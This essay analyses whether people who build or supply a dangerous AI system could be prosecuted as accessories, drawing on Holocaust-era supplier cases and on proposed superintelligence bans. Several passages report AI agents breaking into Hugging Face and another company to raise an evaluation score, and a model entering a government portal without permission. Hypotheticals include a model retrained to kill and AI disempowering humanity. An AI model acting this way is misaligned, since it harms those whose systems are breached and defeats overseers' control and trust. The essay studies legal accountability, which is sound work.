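None of these offences covers a risk that someone merely knows about. An engineer who believes there is a one in ten chance of mass death does not believe that murder *will* happen, and he does not intend it. Prosecutors would need a law against endangering people. New York has one that carries up to seven years in prison for recklessly creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable. A breach is a crime even if nobody is hurt. In 1993, for example, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction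 of the Science Museum in London over the danger of legionella bacteria from its cooling towers.

A laboratory is a workplace, so the British law could apply to one in principle. But the maximum prison sentence for an individual is only two years, and a court would need convincing evidence that the danger was real and not speculative. Such evidence is easy to provide for bacteria in a cooling tower, but much harder for a kind of system nobody has built before.

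The Rome Statute covers attempts and those who assist them, but it has no general offence of conspiracy. The Genocide Convention punishes conspiracy, but only to commit genocide, so it is of little use against a plan to kill people regardless of their group. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with attempting, planning or assisting the replacement of humanity by AI.

### Making it a crime to build the system

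Several legislatures have considered a more direct approach. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it later that month. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying *artificial superintelligence*, which broadly means AI more capable than people.

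In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or try to get round it. They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside a company if they violate the law recklessly.

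Such a law would fill most of the gaps described above. Prosecutors could bring charges before anyone died, without proving that anybody wanted deaths. Because the crime would be building the system, the builder would be the principal, and the general federal law on aiding and abetting could apply to anyone who knowingly helped. A defence lawyer might object that Congress had deliberately limited prison to decision-makers and outsiders, and a court would have to decide whether it had.

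The ban would also cover loss of control, because one part of the definition applies to systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government. The other part is more troublesome because its threshold is unclear. In the sponsors' summary, it covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing systems arguably do already, depending on which tasks and which humans one chooses. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test as beating humans in *most* domains or tasks, which is considerably stricter. Anyone who could face 20 years in prison under the ban is entitled to know which test applies.

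The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is clearer. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, Stan reports. A prosecutor could use the laboratory's computing records to prove that a system reached that threshold, without asking a jury to predict what the system might do. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous system below the threshold.

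According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal statement that the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

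In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, published a version as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition, which Mondaq quotes, covers an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. This again covers loss of control without any killing. The bill addresses suppliers too, since it would restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs for developing such a system. Someone who helped break the ban would be an accessory only if breaking it were a criminal offence, so the bill's penalties matter as much as its definition.

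More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government opposes it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading was set for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq this one was unlikely to get much further.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect the developer of an advanced model from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect a developer that had published both documents but carelessly failed to notice the risk. It would not protect Marsh if he had consciously taken an unjustified risk.

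Australia's government is considering an offence that would avoid the problem of the missing principal. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported in November 2026 that the offence would apply to AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Because the offence would be the company's own failure, the model's conduct would not need to be a crime, and no human would need to have ordered it.

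The Australian proposal followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI model entered a government health-statistics portal without permission. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that ministers were also considering criminal penalties for egregious breaches of safety standards, with legislation expected in 2027. They had not yet decided what level of knowledge or negligence to require. If they require knowledge that the model would cause harm, a company that had only taken a risk could escape prosecution. If negligence is enough, the law would cover that company too, but prosecutors could charge it only after harm had occurred, and after extinction it would be too late to prosecute.

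## How the tests would apply to people who build such a system

Most people who work on an AI project, or sell to one, have no say in its purpose. If the people in charge were planning to kill, a prosecutor would have to charge the others as accessories, and the post-war cases suggest that the results would vary widely.

Suppose that Marsh and two other executives of his laboratory privately agree in January to build a system that will kill people and replace them with machines. The other six hundred employees think they are improving the general model the laboratory sells to hospitals and law firms. In October the system kills nine thousand people in one city before the army shuts it down, and the courts survive to hear the case. The three executives are guilty of murder, and six other people helped them.

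| Contributor | Contribution | Knowledge of the plan | Purpose | Likely result | Nearest defendant, and the main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Ships chips for training the system | An executive tells her in March | No | Guilty under the knowledge test for later shipments | Bruno Tesch, but his gas did the killing itself |
| Cloud operator | Runs the data centre | She sees only heavy use | No | Not guilty | Karl Weinbacher, but his employer probably knew |
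| General-purpose researcher | Makes training cheaper | A friend tells him in May | No | Probably guilty under the knowledge test for later work | Irmgard Furchner, but her employer did nothing lawful |
| Engineer who adapts the system | Trains it to stop refusing to kill | His manager explains the plan in June | A court could infer it | Guilty under the knowledge test, probably under the purpose test too | Kurt Prüfer, but he had seen the bodies |
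| Safety evaluator | Tests the system | She finds the plan in July | No | Depends on what she does next | Joachim Drosihn, but he could not stop anything |
| Director | Votes for the budget | He stops Marsh from telling him in August | No | Guilty if he strongly suspected the truth and wilful blindness counts | Wilhelm Mann, but nobody had tried to tell him |

The chip seller is in much the same position as Tesch, if his stenographer told the truth. She has learned what her goods are for and goes on selling them. Marsh's use of the chips to serve hospitals as well does not help her. Her lawyers would do better to argue about contribution, since Marsh may already have had enough chips by March. If her later shipments were still in their crates in October, she helped no more than the Frankfurt court thought Gerhard Peters had. She could also say that she took the executive's remark as a joke,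 which would mean she did not know about the plan. This might be true, since people in the AI industry talk about the end of the world so often.

The cloud operator can judge what the customer is building only from the size of the account. A training run looks much the same from outside whether the model will draft contracts or kill people, so she can infer even less from the volume than Weinbacher could from the orders for Zyklon B. But she provides a continuing service and could end it within minutes. If her own staff show her in September what the system is for, she cannot argue that she learned too late to stop supplying it.

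The researcher resembles Furchner, the secretary at Stutthof, because he does ordinary technical work for people he knows are planning murder. Unlike the camp, Marsh's laboratory also has honest customers, and the German rule on neutral professional acts would protect the researcher if his work improved only the hospital product. But the hospitals and the plan depend on the same model, so it is hard to see what would protect him after May. Publishing a paper two years earlier was not a crime, even if Marsh's team relied on it heavily.

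Of the six, the engineer who adapts the system faces the greatest legal risk. Like Prüfer, he needs to know what the customer wants in order to do the job, and a model retrained to kill on command has no civilian use. Even if he cares only about his salary, a court could find that he acted in order to make the killing possible, because that was his assignment. Unlike Prüfer, who had watched his ovens burn the dead and knew that they worked, the engineer might say that he never thought the system would succeed. This would be hard to believe if he had tested it himself.

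The evaluator measures what the system can do and whether it obeys. If she writes in July that it is dangerous and must not leave the building, she has not helped Marsh, whatever she knows. If she goes on running the tests that he relies on to know when the system is ready, she is helping him much as a technician would by checking that a gas chamber is airtight. Drosihn had no power over the deliveries, but an evaluator can stop a release if the firm requires her signature before any release.

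The director sits on the board but did not attend the January meeting. When Marsh begins to explain the plan over dinner, the director says he would rather not know about it when he votes. Unlike Mann, who had only read uninformative reports, the director has deliberately avoided an answer. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that he thought it highly probable that Marsh was planning murder. If he feared only that Marsh was skimping on safety tests, he was not wilfully blind to murder.

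### Why 10 percent is not knowledge

Nobody has reported a plan like Marsh's at a real AI company. Staff have instead said they believe the technology might kill everyone, even though its makers want it to go well.

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which has run such surveys since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a median estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. About half put the chance at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter at 25 percent or more. Only a tenth of the people contacted replied, and AI Impacts thought that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

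In 2023 the median estimate was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People often shorten this, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) when he describes the median view as something like a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The difference matters in law because disempowerment need not involve killing.

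Someone who gives an outcome a 5 or 10 percent chance expects it not to happen. That falls well short of both knowledge under the Rome Statute and the high probability that American courts require for wilful blindness.

The researchers' estimate also covers catastrophes from all future AI, including accidents, whereas an accessory must know that a principal is committing or will commit a crime. Suppose a researcher accepts the 10 percent figure, thinks there is a one in five chance that his own employer's system would be responsible, and expects half of the bad outcomes to involve mass killing. He then believes there is a 1 percent chance that his employer's system will cause a mass killing (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50). The chance that somebody at the company will cause one deliberately is smaller.

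Some people give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent. It reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A 70 percent belief might meet the loose definition of knowledge that Judge Berzon used in the Cisco case, awareness of a "substantial likelihood". But the belief would have to be that somebody was going to commit a crime, and neither man's estimate is about that.

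Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked a different panel a question closer to murder, the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08 percent and 2 percent if it is slow. A contributor who agreed with this panel would know even less about any particular killing.

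### When a believed risk could be enough

Conditional intent does not require a minimum probability of death. A German court would ask whether the person saw a real chance of deaths and accepted them, and most AI staff who discuss the risk seem far from accepting them. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, as saying he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" to improve humanity's chances by 1 percent. A person who feels that way has not decided to go ahead whatever the outcome.

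The danger to the staff themselves also counts in their favour, because people who endanger themselves usually trust that nothing will go wrong. In 2016 two men raced their cars through central Berlin and killed another driver. Germany's Federal Court of Justice quashed their first murder convictions in 2018, partly because the trial court had not properly considered the risk to the men's own lives. The court also held that an intention formed when the drivers could no longer stop came too late to support a murder conviction. After a retrial, it upheld one man's murder conviction.

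Suppose tests show that an AI model repeatedly tries to kill people in simulations. An executive refuses to delay the launch for repairs and writes to a colleague that being first is worth some deaths. A court could then find that he had accepted the deaths. An engineer who read the message and kept preparing the launch might be his accessory under German law, because the executive's conditional intent would count as intent.

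Recklessness does not require the defendant to have accepted the harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), three men in Massachusetts played actual Russian roulette with a revolver holding one cartridge, and the third shot himself. The state's highest court upheld manslaughter convictions against the other two. The judges said the two had no duty to stop him from playing, but did have a duty not to join in.

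The Russian roulette case is uncomfortable for companies racing one another, since each can encourage the others by carrying on. But AI may have large benefits to weigh against the risk, while Russian roulette has none. A prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was unjustified, and might point to other industries' standards. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require a company to reduce it.

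A court would also have to consider how each person's work affected the risk. Irving was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Someone in a post like that might think there is a 50 percent chance of everyone dying and still not be reckless, because the job is to reduce that risk. A product manager who cancels safety tests to save two weeks could be more culpable, even if he thinks the risk is only 2 percent.

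### People who welcome being replaced

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, does not regard the replacement of humans by AI as a catastrophe. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested that AI systems might become humanity's "successors" and that humans should not resist their rise. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

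None of this means wanting anyone killed. Sutton argues for cooperation without central control, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that it could help both AI and humans flourish. A person can welcome successors the way most parents do, and a peaceful handover might involve no crime.

Suppose a programmer hopes that machines will exterminate people. He works on faster training methods and thinks there is only a one in ten thousand chance that his work will make any difference. Low odds do not by themselves disprove purpose, because a man who fires a rifle at somebody a mile away, hoping to hit him, intends to kill even though he expects to miss. But to be an accomplice, the programmer must also assist a principal, the person who commits the crime, and he has none if nobody at his laboratory plans to kill.

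Someone who works for Marsh, half suspects the plan, and stays in order to help it along meets the purpose test, but he may not meet the knowledge test because he does not know that the killing will happen. Suppliers are usually harder to convict under the purpose test, but here it could convict someone who might be acquitted under the knowledge test. The International Criminal Court's ruling in Bemba's case would probably clear him, because it requires both an aim to facilitate the offence and knowledge that it will occur. In England, section 44 of the Serious Crime Act might apply to him, since it concerns people who intend to assist.

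An engineer's essays about the end of humanity would be damaging evidence at trial, but a court should treat them carefully. His opinion about what ought to happen over the next thousand years shows little about what he meant to do when he wrote a piece of code.

### What could prove knowledge

The case against Tesch depended on what three employees remembered about his reports and remarks. An AI company keeps years of searchable messages, and a prosecutor would ask for those first. They might show that senior staff were more afraid than they said in public. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible words for the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, added that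 senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones.

A prosecutor could use these statements to decide where to look, but they don't prove anything about any particular executive. Using Marks's generalisation against a director would repeat the weakest argument in Hamburg, that a deputy must know whatever his employer knows. A private message from the director would be much better evidence.

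Evan Hubinger was more specific about safeguards. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10 percent, he wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that an AI far more capable than people does what they want. If Anthropic released such a system without a plan, he could hardly say he thought it had one. However, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving a personal view. It also notes that he later called the risk from today's models low, which would help the defence in a case about a model already on sale.

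Companies also publish documents about their own risks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a Risk Report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, as well as system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. A director or major supplier who has read such a document cannot claim to have been unaware of the danger. But knowing about a disclosed risk is different from knowing about a murder plan, and a company that publishes its test results looks more careful than one that hides them. The useful evidence would show that what happened next differed from the report, for example that managers switched off a promised safeguard.

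Staff letters are weaker evidence than they may seem. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the American government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary.

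The open letter quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", though this is not guaranteed. It then says that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, with effects that are hard to predict. A signature is some evidence that the signer knew this. It does not show that he expected deaths, and his lawyer would use the same letter to show that he had tried to reduce the danger. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, it could also help prove what the companies knew.

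The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence than any of these opinions. The agents also broke into a second company, and they did both to get a higher score on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused its training because of it. He later said that the industry might have to pace development. If OpenAI's agents attacked someone else in the same way, Altman could not claim to have been unaware of the risk, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable.

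Treating frank estimates as confessions could suppress them. If staff think that writing "10 percent" could get them prosecuted, they will stop writing it, and the managers who most need the warning will not get it. Coxon said publicly that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake but that Anthropic understood it well. A court that looked only at awareness would therefore treat the more thoughtful company more harshly. Courts should give more weight to what people did after a warning than to the fact that they voiced one.

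### Quitting and reporting

Somebody who resigns may still be liable for help he has already given. In *R v Becerra* (1975), a burglar named Becerra handed his companion a knife, heard someone coming, said "let's go" and climbed out of a window. The companion then stabbed a man to death with the knife. The English Court of Appeal let Becerra's murder conviction stand because he had not done enough to withdraw.

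Marsh's engineer would face the same problem if he finished retraining the system in June, resigned in July and said nothing, because his work would still be in the system when it killed people in October. The cloud operator would have a stronger defense if she learned the truth and shut down the account before resigning, because Marsh would lose her help at once.

Reporting is safer because, under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice escapes liability if, before the crime, he makes his help wholly ineffective, warns the police in time, or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent it. The chip seller cannot recall chips that Marsh has installed, but she can call the police. German law broadly requires an accessory to prevent the crime, though a serious attempt is enough if the crime fails for another reason or happens without the benefit of his help.

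It matters whom the person tells. The evaluator achieves nothing by reporting the plan to Marsh, and little more by sending a memo to a manager who may be part of it. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI safety staff against retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, so an evaluator there may be able to report the plan lawfully despite her employer's confidentiality rules.

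Even a prompt report may not undo every offence. If the researcher kept working for two months after his friend told him before going to the police, he might have a complete defence to murder in some places. But he would have to hope for leniency under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act, because that offence can be committed before anyone is killed.

In the realistic case, nobody has planned a crime that an engineer could withdraw from. Coxon worked for three years on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing he has described would make him an accessory to murder, whether he stayed or left. Leaving could affect a later charge of recklessness, because he would have no part in decisions to release new systems.

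### Does the comparison with the camps hold?

Teachers of professional ethics already use the Topf case with technologists. FASPE, which runs fellowships built around visits to Holocaust sites, has a programme for designers and engineers. A schedule from FASPE (2025) includes a session on Topf and Sons and on whether, and when, being a professional can be morally neutral. In an essay published by FASPE, one fellow describes how a person accepts a narrow task, then a measure of success, and finally the idea that ethics is someone else's responsibility, until "the sum of reasonable steps creates an unreasonable system".

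That describes well how a researcher in Marsh's laboratory might come to ignore what his friend had told him, but it is a moral lesson, and a court could not use it to determine when he became guilty. Another essay from FASPE quotes a 1938 letter in which the Topf brothers told their staff that the firm put "invention, creativity and proficiency before capital". Many AI researchers could say the same of themselves. Under the knowledge test, a love of clever engineering is no more an excuse than any other motive.

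Journalists more often compare AI researchers with the builders of the atomic bomb. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that scientists had real influence over the bomb and so bore serious responsibility for it. It also likens today's AI leaders to Herman Kahn, a strategist who calculated that nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans. The comparison suits people who calmly discuss enormous risks, but it is less helpful for judging complicity, because the scientists knew they were making a weapon for their own government to use in a war.

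By spring 1943, when Prüfer and Schultze were travelling to Birkenau, the SS was murdering people there daily. Nobody can observe human extinction in advance. That difference is decisive for anyone who merely fears a catastrophe, so the cases against Tesch and Prüfer do not support convicting a researcher who answered "10 percent" in a survey. But it does not help the people who know about Marsh's plan. If an SS officer had told Tesch in 1940 that the camps would use his gas on prisoners the following year, and Tesch had supplied it for that purpose, he would have been just as guilty once they did.

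AI also has far more lawful uses than Zyklon B had. Very little of that gas went into the gas chambers, so a large share of lawful use cannot by itself protect someone who knows about the unlawful use, but it does make innocent explanations much easier to believe. A general training method may spread to thousands of users within months, and its inventor cannot track what they all do with it.

Some of those uses already involve killing. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about rogue machines distracts from AI that obeys orders, and cites reporting that the Israeli army used a tool called Lavender to draw up kill lists in Gaza. An engineer who maintained such a tool would know that people might die, so his case would be closer to the old ones than a case about a possible catastrophe. The legal argument would be about whether particular strikes were crimes,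 whether he knew they were and perhaps, as in Perišić's case, whether he had directed his help at those crimes.

Many people in the field took their jobs to prevent the harm, which hardly anyone at Topf could say. An honest effort to make a system safer is strong evidence against purpose and conditional intent, and usually against recklessness too, but it does not excuse helping a known murderer. If Marsh's evaluator stays after July because she hopes to sabotage the release, she needs to act on that hope, or at least collect evidence for the police, because otherwise a court will see only that she went on testing.

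Critics also doubt whether the percentages mean anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support them, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the press treats people as authorities on extinction because they build the technology. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought it low or said that nobody knew enough to estimate it (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

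A baseless estimate can still be good evidence of what its author believed, provided he meant it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. If he were right, the company's warnings would not show that its staff foresaw anything. Coxon insists that the fear is genuine. Even if a jury believes him, a charge of recklessly endangering people requires proof of a real danger, and the defendant's own guess would not prove it. The prosecutor would need experts on the particular system, and the defence could easily find others who disagreed.
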